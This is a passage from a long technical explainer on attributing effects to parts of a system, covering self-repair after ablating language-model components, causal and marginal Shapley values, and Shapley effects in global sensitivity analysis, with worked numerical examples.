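Part of the repair comes from *LayerNorm*, the step in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before calculating the logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and whatever remains has a larger effect on the logits. Suppose the correct word's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the smaller divisor scales everything up by 2%. Removing the head leaves 9.5, which becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no later head or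 neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough. Zeroing can distort the divisor so much that removing a helpful head raises the logit.

They also found *anti-erasure*, in which later neurons partly cancel a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this cancellation, but they differed from one text to another. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the words examined.

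A more speculative explanation is that several heads can do the same job, and each acts only if the job has not already been done. The backup heads copy names in other texts even without a lesion, which supports this idea. But Rushing and Nanda note that some basic types of head do not seem to have replacements.

### Backups that switch on, or brakes that come off?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a response to damage already occurs in the intact model. They tested four models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, the *core*, carried slightly more than half of the preference for the correct answer.

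They varied the core's signal gradually instead of removing it. A *dose* of 1 is the core's normal activation, −1 is its activation on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the answer, and described the result with a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here, *own* is the unit's contribution at dose 0, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. Suppose *own* is 1 and γ is −3. The unit then contributes −2 when the core is intact, −0.5 at dose 0.5 and +1 at dose 0. The middle value is halfway between the other two, so the unit did not switch from opposing the answer to rescuing it, although someone who measured only the intact core and dose 0 would conclude that it had.

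Of 81 later units, 68 depended reliably on the core, and 52 of those counteracted it. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted those at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. This is good evidence for a gradual response, though other smooth curves might fit as well. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked. This need not contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure, because swapping a signal for its opposite may shrink the residual stream much less than removing a head does.

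The dose scale also shows a fault in zeroing. For the earlier unit that is at 3 or 7, the midpoint is 5, so mean ablation is always a dose of 0. Zeroing a 7 is a dose of −2.5, far beyond the opposite answer. Zeroing a 3 is a dose of +2.5, which strengthens the signal instead of removing it, because 0 is even further from 7 than 3 is.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that opposition between parts is normal. In five of seven model families, each layer of the intact network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just added. The pattern appeared only later in training. It was absent from GPT-2, where backup heads were first found, so it can't explain those heads.

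Gong and colleagues still describe those heads as dormant until the main heads fail. Their results are partly compatible with the straight-line rule. A unit with own = 3 and γ = −3 contributes nothing in the intact model and 3 at dose 0, so it would look dormant even though it always responds to the core. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed their rule, and all seven opposed the core. The rule does not explain the other three, and Ahmad and colleagues' main results come from a single task with a one-word answer.

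*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both processes occur. As it removed ten heads from a small model one by one, the backup heads contributed more and the heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped. It then kept the ten heads' output but blocked particular later heads from receiving it. The suppressing heads again suppressed the answer less, as the release account predicts. The backup heads did not contribute more, so their response to the full lesion can't come simply from losing that direct input.

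### Checks an experimenter can run

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with a second replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did this, using zero ablation and then mean ablation. A part that matters only when it is zeroed may be supplying a constant, which its average activation preserves. In a Shapley analysis, the experimenter should also measure the network's score with every part replaced, under each method, because the Shapley values divide the difference between that score and the intact network's score.

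A control lesion shows how much damage comes from removing parts at random. In the seven-model comparison, mean ablation of the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical task lowered performance by 7.88% on average, but ablating random units the same way lowered it by 5.82%. Without the control, an investigator would have attributed the whole drop to the chosen units' role in the task, even though ablating random units caused a drop most of that size.

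To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's effect in the intact model and again after removing the main parts, and look for effects that grow. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by this growth placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single lesions and 50% for chance. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only about 40%, so the result depended on which heads were missing and not just on how badly the model was disturbed. On eight other models, adding the heads found this way to an incomplete explanation of the model's behaviour worked better than adding random heads. The method requires the experimenter to know the main parts already.

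Freezing values elsewhere in the network helps to locate the source of the repair. The experimenter removes a part while holding LayerNorm's divisor at its normal value, and any repair that disappears was caused by the change in scaling. Holding suspected backups at their normal outputs then tests whether they cause the rest. When Gong and colleagues froze the suspected backups after removing the main heads, the model's preference for the correct name fell sharply.

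## How are shares assigned when one part acts through another?

A part that affects the outcome only through another part can receive none, some or all of the credit. Its share depends on the choice of coalition function, not on the Shapley formula, because v(S) depends on what the parts outside S do, and those parts may or may not respond to the parts inside S.

Suppose part A switches on part B, and B produces an output of 100. A lesion to either part stops the output, so each part has a share of 50 and the two look synergistic. If an investigator instead starts with both parts off, switching on either one by hand produces the full output. The parts then look redundant, although each still has a share of 50.

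Most research on this question takes the second approach and treats the inputs of a prediction model as the parts. The investigator fixes the inputs in the coalition at their actual values in the case under study and averages the model's output over possible values of the other inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways of doing this averaging.

### Three coalition functions

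One example is a chain in which the season affects the temperature, which affects how many people rent bicycles. The numbers here are illustrative. Let x₁ be a score for the season, positive in the warmer half of the year, and let x₂ be the temperature in degrees above the yearly average. Both average 0 over the year, and for a given season score the temperature averages 0.5 × x₁. A model predicts rentals, relative to the yearly average, as 4 × x₂, and does not use the season. On a day with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, it predicts 12 rentals above average. Days with that season score average only 1 degree above the yearly average.

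| Version | How the missing inputs vary | v(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | As they do overall, whatever the values of the inputs in S | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] |
| Conditional | As they do in cases where the inputs in S happen to have these values | E[f(X) \| X_S = x_S] |
| Causal | As they would if somebody set the inputs in S to these values | E[f(X) \| do(X_S = x_S)] |

Here f is the model, and E[ ] stands for the average.

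The conditional and causal versions differ when the coalition contains an effect but not its cause. In a salary example from *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, age affects education. Employees with a degree may differ in age from the whole workforce, so when the coalition contains the degree but not age, the conditional version averages over the ages of employees with that degree. The causal version still averages over the ages of the whole workforce, because giving somebody a degree does not change their age.

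In the bicycle chain these two versions agree:

| Inputs in the coalition | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Season | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Temperature | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Both | 12 | 12 | 12 |

In the marginal version, the season adds nothing in either order, so the shares are 0 for the season and 12 for the temperature. In the causal version, the season adds 4 if it comes first, which leaves 8 for the temperature. If it comes second, it adds nothing, and the temperature gets all 12. The causal shares are the averages over the two orders, 2 for the season and 10 for the temperature.

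Heskes and colleagues also discuss *asymmetric Shapley values*, a proposal by Christopher Frye and colleagues to use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. The season must then come first, so it gets 4, which is all the credit for the one degree it would lead us to expect. The temperature gets 8 for the other two degrees.

### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues split each marginal contribution in two. The *direct effect* is the change in output when an input takes its actual value and the missing inputs vary as before. The *indirect effect* is the further change that occurs because setting the input also changes how the missing inputs vary.

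The season has no direct effect, because the model does not use it. When the season is set first, it raises the expected temperature from 0 to 1, which is an indirect effect of 4. When it is set second, it has no effect, because the temperature is already fixed. Its causal share is the average of the two, 2, and is entirely indirect. The temperature's share of 10 is entirely direct, since setting the temperature does not change the season. In the marginal version, setting one input never changes the missing ones, so all the shares are direct.

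Heskes and colleagues compared the versions on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal shares were nearly the same for both days, with the credit going to temperature, even though 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. The causal shares were split between season and temperature and differed between the two days, while the asymmetric shares went mostly to season. Heskes and colleagues consider the causal explanation the most natural, but say that user studies would have to confirm this.

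### An arrow that changes nothing except the shares

Adding an arrow to the causal graph can abruptly change asymmetric values, even if the arrow represents no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average output is ½. In the case being explained, both inputs are 0. Setting one input to 0 leaves the expected output at ½, and then setting the other to 0 lowers it to 0. The input set second is therefore credited with −½, and averaged over the two orders, each input's share is −¼.

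Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second changes neither the data nor the model, and the marginal, conditional and causal shares stay the same. But the asymmetric calculation now has to put the first input before the second, so its shares change to 0 and −½. It depends on which arrows exist but not on their strength, so a doubtful arrow can matter as much as a well-established one.

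Heskes and colleagues still see a use for asymmetric values when events have a clear order in time. They cite theories that people tend to credit or blame the first cause in such a sequence.

### Inputs to a program or causes in the world?

In 2020 Dominik Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal version is already the causal one if the aim is to explain an algorithm. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) sets out their reasoning with two causal graphs. The season affects the temperature in the world, but in the computer they are two separate numbers, and changing the season's number does not change the temperature's. Intervening on one input therefore leaves the others unchanged, which gives the marginal coalition function. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) likewise treats causal links in the world as irrelevant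 to an algorithm's output.

Heskes and colleagues choose not to separate the two graphs. They object that marginal shares give nothing to root causes with strong indirect effects, such as genetic markers.

The two sides answer different questions. From the marginal share of 0, a programmer can correctly conclude that the model does not use the season. Someone who wants to know why the forecast is high that day also needs to know that warm seasons bring warm days. The case for the marginal version is much weaker for parts inside a brain or an artificial network, because changing one part's signal there changes the signals of later parts.

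Rozenfeld also argues against the conditional version. He shows that, with two inputs, the conditional shares are the average of the asymmetric shares for two graphs with opposite causal directions. In the bicycle example, X₁ gets 4 if it affects X₂ and 0 if X₂ affects it, so its conditional share is 2. Using the conditional version thus amounts to assuming causal links in both directions, even if a hidden common cause produces the whole correlation.

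The marginal version has a different weakness in that it combines inputs that never occur together, such as an age below 16 and a driving licence. These combinations are unlike the data the model was trained on, so the shares can be wrong. Rozenfeld regards combining such inputs as a practical problem rather than an error of principle.

### Credit only for what a part adds

The asymmetric share of 8 counts only the two degrees of temperature that the season does not explain. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) develop a similar idea into a general measure in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*. A part's *intrinsic causal contribution* is what it adds to what it inherits from earlier parts. In their example, a delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay is only the extra delay that B adds.

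The calculation treats each train's delay as a function of the delays that directly affect it and a *noise term*, which stands for everything else. Substituting these functions into one another gives C's delay as a function of the three noise terms alone. These terms are independent of one another and are the members of the coalitions. The coalition function measures how much uncertainty about C's delay disappears when the noise terms in S are known, and the Shapley value divides the total among the noise terms. Uncertainty can be measured by variance, for example, so the shares describe how delays vary across many days, not how late C was on one day.

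Suppose A's delay has a variance of 9. B passes on A's delay and adds its own, with a variance of 4. C passes on B's total delay and adds its own, with a variance of 1. The variance of C's total delay is 14, and the intrinsic contributions are 9 from A, 4 from B and 1 from C. Making B arrive on time every day would remove 13 of the 14, including the 9 that come from A.

Janzing and colleagues accept that both numbers measure influence. They give the example of three authors who each write one section of a document and pass it on. The last author contributes only one section but could have changed all three. An error in the first section is the first author's contribution, but one could also blame the other two for not correcting it.

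An experimenter usually can't control a noise term. Janzing and colleagues therefore propose a *structure-preserving intervention*, in which B still responds to A. The experimenter observes A's delay, draws an extra delay at random from B's usual distribution, and delays B by the sum of the two. Any relation between the random draw and C's delay then reflects B's own effect. But calculating the intrinsic contributions requires the functions as well as the graph. Different functions can fit the same graph and data yet give different contributions, so even unlimited observations may not determine the shares.

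### Tracing a change to its source

A system's output can change because its inputs changed or because its *mechanism*, the way it turns inputs into outputs, changed. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore include the mechanism among the parts that receive a share.

Suppose a worker's weekly pay rises from 300 to 480 because the hours rise from 30 to 40 and the hourly rate, the mechanism that turns hours into pay, rises from 10 to 12. The new rate adds 60 at the old hours and 80 at the new hours, so the mechanism's share is the average, 70. The extra hours add 100 at the old rate and 120 at the new rate, so their share is 110. The two shares add up to the rise of 180. The calculation uses two amounts the worker never received, the pay for 30 hours at the new rate and for 40 hours at the old one. An investigator therefore has to know or estimate both the old and the new mechanism.

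In *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022) used a related method to explain why a system that matches advertisements to internet searches produced an unusual number of matches per search on certain days. For each category of search, they modelled how this number depended on search volume and advertiser demand. They then calculated what the number would have been if some of these inputs had returned to their values on a reference day, while the unmeasured conditions of the unusual day stayed the same. A causal Shapley value averages over such conditions, so they consider it unsuitable for explaining a single change.

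The shares add up to the change that the inputs explain. This can differ from the observed change because unmeasured conditions also differ between the two days. In simulations, the method was more accurate than earlier ones. Nobody knows the true shares for the real system, so the researchers could only check whether the results made sense in light of outside events.

### The prediction or the real outcome?

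The bicycle shares divide a model's prediction. *Do-Shapley values* instead divide the expected value of the real outcome, Y:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Some researchers use "causal Shapley value" for both, but the results can differ greatly, as an example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, shows. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading:

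glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 if the patient has diabetes + noise

In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. With a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 87% if the patient ate 40 grams of carbohydrates and about 21% if the patient ate 60 grams. The larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading, so diabetes is a less likely explanation. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated among patients overall, but they become related among patients with the same glucose reading, because both affect it. Statisticians call this *collider bias*.

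Conditional Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative share, which a reader could mistake for evidence that it protects against diabetes. The causal Shapley value for the model's prediction is also negative. The do-Shapley values of breakfast and glucose are both 0, because neither causes diabetes in this example.

Martin and Haufe call the negative causal share false. This criticism is fair if the share is supposed to describe diabetes. But the share correctly describes the model, since a good model lowers its prediction when the patient has eaten more. The do-Shapley values are also correct, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know which measurement is informative.

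Martin and Haufe's own measure, *cc-Shapley*, answers the doctor's question. It observes the part under study but intervenes on the others:

E[Y | X_j = x_j, do(X_S = x_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

cc-Shapley averages this difference over coalitions with the usual Shapley weights. Setting the glucose value by intervention removes its dependence on breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gives no information about diabetes and gets a share of 0. Glucose gets a positive share when the reading is high for the breakfast eaten. In a second simulated example, a high body-mass index seemed to lower the risk of diabetes under conditional Shapley values, and cc-Shapley removed this effect too.

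These shares may not add up to the total, because the measure treats the part under study differently from the rest. A share also does not show that a part causes the outcome. Glucose, for example, receives a share for diabetes only because it is a sign of the disease.

### Merging equivalent interventions

In the bicycle example, setting the season makes no difference once the temperature is fixed, so two rows of the table must have the same value. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* uses such repeated values to calculate the shares exactly. If every route from a part to the outcome passes through parts already in the coalition, adding that part cannot change the result. The algorithm uses the causal graph to find all groups of equivalent coalitions, calculates one value per group, and gives it the group's combined weight.

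How much computation is saved by grouping coalitions that must have the same value depends on the graph. A chain of 20 parts has 1,048,576 coalitions but at most 21 different values, because only the coalition member nearest the outcome matters. If all 20 parts act directly on the outcome, no coalitions can be grouped. Across 156 datasets, there were often far fewer groups than coalitions. When there are too many groups to evaluate, a companion method uses each calculation to evaluate a new group, and its error almost disappears once it has covered them all.

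When investigators have only observations, a hidden common cause can also make an intervention's effect impossible to work out from the data. An effect is *identifiable* if the graph and the observed data determine it. The same work proves that the do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each part alone is identifiable. With 20 parts, an investigator therefore makes 20 checks before the calculation, rather than one for every coalition. If any check fails, the investigator needs more assumptions or more data. Investigators who can set the parts directly can measure the effects instead.

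### If the causal graph is wrong

Heskes and colleagues constructed four causal explanations for the same data. With the numbers from the bicycle example, the shares of X₁ and X₂ are:

| True relation | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ affects X₂ | 0, 12 | 2, 10 | 4, 8 | 2, 10 | 4, 8 |
| X₂ affects X₁ | 0, 12 | 2, 10 | 0, 12 | 0, 12 | 0, 12 |
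| A hidden cause affects both | 0, 12 | 2, 10 | 2, 10 | 0, 12 | 0, 12 |
| Each affects the other | 0, 12 | 2, 10 | 2, 10 | 2, 10 | 2, 10 |

Every pair of shares adds up to 12, so a correct total is not evidence that the graph is right. The marginal shares do not use a graph, and they still correctly show that the model uses only X₂. The indirect credit for X₁ is unreliable if the graph is in doubt, so an investigator could calculate the causal shares under each plausible graph and report the range, which here is 0 to 2 for X₁.

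Heskes and colleagues' method needs a rough causal order rather than a complete graph. For correlated inputs at the same level, the analyst must also decide whether they affect each other or share a hidden cause. In the last two rows, this decision alone determines whether X₁ receives any credit.

With do-Shapley values, an error in the graph can make even the total wrong. In the diabetes example the true total is zero, but an investigator who mistakenly drew an arrow from glucose to diabetes would usually calculate a nonzero total. Intrinsic contributions can change when the graph omits a part. If the graph of the trains leaves out A, B's noise term includes A's delay, and B's contribution rises from 4 to 13. The tests of the exact algorithm treated graphs learned from data as correct, so its near-perfect accuracy applies only to the shares implied by those graphs.

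A correct graph may not be enough either. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Suppose half the applicants are men and half of each sex have good credit, so 25% get a loan. Knowing either Alice's sex or her bad credit lowers her chance from 25% to 0. Her sex and her credit therefore each get a share of −12.5 percentage points in both the causal and marginal versions, even though the bank never looked at her credit.

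A bank that first rejected everyone with bad credit and then rejected the remaining women would make the same decisions. Alice's shares would also be the same, although that bank would have rejected her for her credit. To tell the two banks apart, Urbaniak and colleagues model the credit check as a separate step and hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed one. If she had been a man who had not failed a credit check, the original bank would have given her the loan, so their method assigns more responsibility to her sex than to her credit.

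## How do Shapley effects divide the variance of a model's output?

Engineers and scientists often run computer models without knowing the inputs exactly. Owen (2016), in *Sobol' Indices*, describes a simplified model of a river that may overflow a dyke. The model has eight uncertain inputs, including the river's highest annual flow, the roughness of its bed and the height of the dyke. One of its outputs is the cost of floods and of the dyke.

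*Global sensitivity analysis* varies all the inputs together over their plausible ranges to find which of them account for most of the spread in the output. Here the parts are the inputs, and the outcome is the output's variance across many runs, not its value in one run.

### Sobol' indices

The coalition function v(S) is the variance that the inputs in S explain:

v(S) = Var(E[Y | X_S])

E[Y | X_S] is the best prediction of the output Y from the inputs in S alone. This prediction is constant when S is empty, so its variance v(∅) is 0, and it equals Y when S contains every input, so v(N) is the whole variance of Y.

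The usual measures are named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. An input's *first-order index* is the proportion of the variance that it explains alone, v({i}) / v(N). Its *total index* is the proportion that remains unexplained, on average, when every other input is known:

[v(N) − v(N without i)] / v(N)

These are the two elementary measures from lesion studies again, what a part achieves alone and its single-lesion effect.

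Suppose Y = X₁ × X₂, where the two inputs are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variance of Y is also 1. Learning that X₁ is 3 doesn't change the best prediction for Y, which is 0 because X₂ averages 0. Neither input explains any of the variance alone, so both first-order indices are 0. But both total indices are 1, because all the variance remains until both inputs are known. Like the nut and bolt, each input has a Shapley value of one half. An input's *Shapley effect* is its Shapley value for this coalition function, divided by the total variance.

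Owen proved in 2014 that when the inputs are independent, the Shapley effect lies between the first-order index and the total index. Under independence, the variance of Y splits into one component for each set of inputs, and these components are the dividends of the coalition function. An input's first-order index includes only the input's own component. The total index also includes the whole component of every larger set that contains the input, while the Shapley effect includes only a share of each, split equally among the inputs in that set. The components are variances, so they can't be negative, which puts the Shapley effect between the two indices. Independent inputs are also never redundant in explaining variance, because redundancy requires a negative dividend.

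As Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, points out, first-order indices add up to at most the whole variance and total indices to at least the whole. In the flood model, 100,000 runs gave these total indices for the cost:

| Input | Total index |
| --- | --- |
| Highest annual flow | 0.48 |
| Roughness of the riverbed | 0.25 |
| Water level downstream | 0.23 |
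| Height of the dyke | 0.17 |
| The other four inputs together | 0.05 |

They add up to 1.18. Total indices count every interaction at least twice, so interactions account for at most 18% of the variance.

### When inputs are correlated

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) examines a model whose output is its first input, Y = X₁. A second input, X₂, is correlated with X₁ but isn't used to compute the output. If both inputs are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, X₂ alone explains 0.8² = 0.64 of the output's variance.

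| Input | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ | 1 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| X₂ | 0.64 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Sum | 1.64 | 0.36 | 1 |

The first-order indices are now larger than the total indices, the reverse of the usual order. Both inputs carry the same 64% of the information about Y. The first-order indices count this shared information twice and the total indices leave it out, so neither column divides the variance any more.

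Statisticians have tried to modify the split into components so that it works for dependent inputs. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, raise two objections to one such modification. It requires every combination of plausible values to be reasonably likely, which rules out many engineering problems and even normally distributed inputs with any correlation. It can also assign an input negative importance, so that an input with no effect on the model's output ranks above one that has an effect.

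Shapley effects avoid both problems because they need only v(S), which is defined however the inputs depend on one another. Learning another input never reduces the variance explained, so no share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1. In *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) showed that the first-order and total indices can mislead even when an analyst uses both, and recommended Shapley effects for dependent inputs.

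Owen's guarantee that the Shapley effect lies between the first-order and total Sobol indices can fail when inputs are correlated. Iooss and Prieur give the example Y = X₁ + X₂X₃, where X₁ and X₃ are correlated. If that correlation is 0.7 and the variances are 1, X₃ has a first-order index of 0.245 and a total index of 0.255, but its Shapley effect is 0.291.

Shapley effects also cannot separate interaction from correlation, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes. Two independent inputs that the model multiplies each get half of the variance, and so do two inputs that are exact copies of each other. *A Shapley-Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, by Rabitti and Borgonovo, extends the method to interactions for this reason.

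### Credit for an input the model ignores

X₂ explains 0.64 of the variance if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second, so its share, averaged over the two orders, is 0.32. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, report that this result has become known as "Shapley's joke".

This result makes sense if the question is what to measure. An engineer who can't measure X₁ could still remove 64% of the uncertainty by measuring X₂, but if X₂'s share were 0, she would think it wasn't worth measuring. Owen and Prieur defend an even more extreme case, in which Y = 1,000,000 × X₁ + X₂ and X₁ is always exactly a million times X₂. The two inputs get equal shares despite their very different coefficients, because either one is enough to work out Y.

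The shares are misleading if the question is how the model works, because they don't show that the model never uses X₂. The problem comes from the conditional coalition function. A marginal one would give X₂ nothing, as it gave the season nothing in the bicycle model.

Herin and colleagues instead keep the conditional function and change the rule for sharing. With two inputs, their *proportional marginal effects* first give each input its total index, here 0.36 and 0, which leaves 0.64 of the variance unassigned. The Shapley value splits that remainder equally, so the inputs get 0.68 and 0.32. The proportional rule splits it in the ratio of the total indices, so X₁ gets all the variance. With more inputs, the rule averages over orders with unequal weights. Herin and colleagues prove that inputs the model doesn't need get 0 and all others get a positive share, if no input is an exact function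 of the rest.

This rule is not additive, because the proportions themselves depend on the scores. It can also give very different shares to nearly identical inputs. Suppose Y = 2X₁ + X₂, both inputs have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The Shapley effects are 50.3% and 49.7%, but the proportional marginal effects are 80% and 20%. The 80/20 split reflects the coefficients, which is useful if they come from known physics. If they are estimates from data in which the two inputs almost always moved together, the 80% could be little more than noise.

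An analyst who only wants to find unused inputs may not need proportional marginal effects, since the total index of X₂ is already 0. Their advantage is that they also divide the whole variance. Herin and colleagues recommend reporting them alongside the Shapley effects. In the example, a proportional marginal effect of 0 would show that the model ignores X₂, and a Shapley effect of 0.32 would show that X₂ is still informative about the output.

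### Estimating the shares

Sampling random orders avoids evaluating every coalition, as it does for lesions, but the analyst still has to estimate the variance that each sampled coalition explains. Goda proposed an efficient method for independent inputs. The analyst draws two complete sets of input values and runs the model on the first. She then replaces the values in the first set with those from the second, one at a time in random order, and runs the model after each replacement. Half the squared difference between the first output and the current one is, on average, the variance due to the inputs replaced so far. The analyst credits any increase to the input just replaced.

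Correlated inputs make this harder because a value from the second set may not fit the values kept from the first. The analyst has to draw replacements that are plausible given the kept values, which can be difficult even when drawing a complete set is easy. For example, a model might first draw the average strength of storms and then the load from one storm. Drawing a load given the average is simple, but some steps require drawing an average given the load, which can be harder.

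Hirono and Goda (2026), in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*, handle this with *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which changes the values in random steps until they follow the required distribution. Stopping after a limited number of steps normally leaves a bias. To remove it, Hirono and Goda run a second chain one step behind the first, using the same random numbers, until the two meet, and calculate a correction from the differences between the chains before they meet. They also share random numbers across the stages of each order, which reduces the noise in the differences used to calculate the shares. They prove that the estimates are unbiased and take a finite expected amount of computing, under conditions that an analyst has to check for each model.

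An analyst who has only a table of past inputs and outputs, and can't run the model again, can use a 2020 method by Broto, Bachoc and Depecker (summarised in Bachoc's slides) that relies on *nearest neighbours*. To estimate how Y varies when X₁ is 3, the method uses the records in which X₁ is closest to 3. Herin and colleagues used this approach on 2,000 simulated positions of a robot arm with eight correlated inputs. The length of the arm's first segment ranked highest under both rules, with a Shapley effect of 35% and a proportional marginal effect of 48%. A different input ranked second under each rule.

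### Inspecting a weld

Iooss and Prieur applied Shapley effects to an ultrasonic test that the French electricity company EDF uses to look for defects in welds. The output was the strength of the echo from a defect. The eleven inputs were four elastic properties of the metal and the orientations of its grains in seven regions of the weld. An earlier study had treated the inputs as independent, but neighbouring regions solidify together, and their orientations had correlations as high as 0.96.

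Iooss and Prieur had time for only 500 runs of the simulator, so they fitted a *metamodel*, a fast statistical approximation, which accounted for 87% of the variance in the simulator's output. They then evaluated the metamodel 300,000 times, using 10,000 random orders.

| Inputs | Shapley effect |
| --- | --- |
| Orientations in regions 1 and 3 | More than 20% each |
| Orientation in region 2 | 11% |
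| Orientations in regions 4 to 7, and one elastic property | 6% to 8% each |
| The other three elastic properties | Less than 3% each |

The last three inputs looked safe to fix at their average values. Fixing them reduced the output's variance by 5.3%, close to their combined share of about 6%. This is a useful check of the shares, but it also used the metamodel, so it can't reveal the metamodel's errors.

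Metamodels built from only 100 or 200 runs gave shares close to the final ones, which Iooss and Prieur also took as a sign that the estimates had settled. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because those metamodels predicted the simulator worse than a constant would have. In an earlier test on a known formula, the shares had quickly become less accurate as the metamodel got worse. The agreement may come more from the correlations among the inputs, which were the same for every metamodel, than from what the metamodels had learned.

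The earlier study had ranked one of the three fixed properties among the influential inputs. Iooss and Prieur attribute the difference to the correlations, but they also changed the shapes of the input distributions, the metamodel and the measure of importance. Running both versions with the same metamodel would have isolated the effect of the correlations.

### Varying an input or removing it

An advantage of sensitivity analysis over lesions is that it keeps the inputs within their plausible ranges and can preserve their correlations. The model then receives only inputs that could occur in practice, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a replacement value for a missing part.

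But the shares depend on the ranges over which the inputs vary. If engineers knew that the dyke was exactly 8 metres high, its height would have a Shapley effect of 0 on the cost of floods, even though removing the dyke could flood the land. The length of the river stretch in Owen's model varies only between 4,990 and 5,010 metres, and its total index for the cost is less than one in a million. Yet by the model's formula, doubling that length without changing the water levels at its ends would raise the river's height by 23%. The tiny index shows that nobody needs to measure the length more precisely, but it doesn't show that the length has little effect on the river. The biologist Richard Lewontin made a similar argument, that shares of variance are not shares of causation.

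Shares of variance also don't show the direction of an input's effect. A higher flow makes the river more likely to overflow and a higher dyke makes it less likely, but both inputs get positive shares. Removing the dyke would show the direction of its effect, but not whether the difference between a dyke of 7 metres and one of 9 matters more than the uncertainty about next year's flow. An engineer needs to know this to decide which measurements to spend money on.

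## Can an outcome be divided among interacting causes at all?

Lewontin's point about variance was part of a broader argument in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 1974) that, when causes interact, there is no fact about how much of a single result each one produced. In Lewontin's example, if two men both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man only prepares the mortar and his partner does all the laying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be an absurd way to divide the credit. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to ask how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

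If he is right, the Shapley value can't be a measurement of such amounts, because it produces shares however the parts interact.

### Seed plus fertilizer, or seed times fertilizer

In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, an essay that dates from 1988, Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can answer this because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. When causes combine by multiplication, Sober argues, the question of how much each contributed may have no answer, although we can still ask what difference each one made.

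Suppose a farmer raises seed from 2 units to 4 and fertilizer from 3 units to 5. In one field the yield in bags is seed plus fertilizer, and in another it is seed times fertilizer.

| Field | Before | More seed only | More fertilizer only | More of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Product | 6 | 12 | 10 | 20 |

In the first field, the extra seed and the extra fertilizer each add 2 bags, whether or not the farmer has added the other. The rise of 4 bags therefore divides into 2 for the seed and 2 for the fertilizer, whichever he adds first.

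In the second field, the seed adds 6 bags if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, while the fertilizer adds 4 or 8. The yield rises by 14 bags, but the separate effects account for only 10. The other 4 appear only when the farmer increases both. The Shapley value splits those 4 equally, which gives the seed 8 and the fertilizer 6. But nothing about the soil or the plants shows that 2 of the 4 bags came from the seed.

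One reply is that the second field can be described just as neatly in ratios. The extra seed doubles the yield and the extra fertilizer multiplies it by 5/3, in either order. This may well be the most useful description of the field. But the ratios describe the difference each cause made, and converting them into a number of bags for each cause would require another convention.

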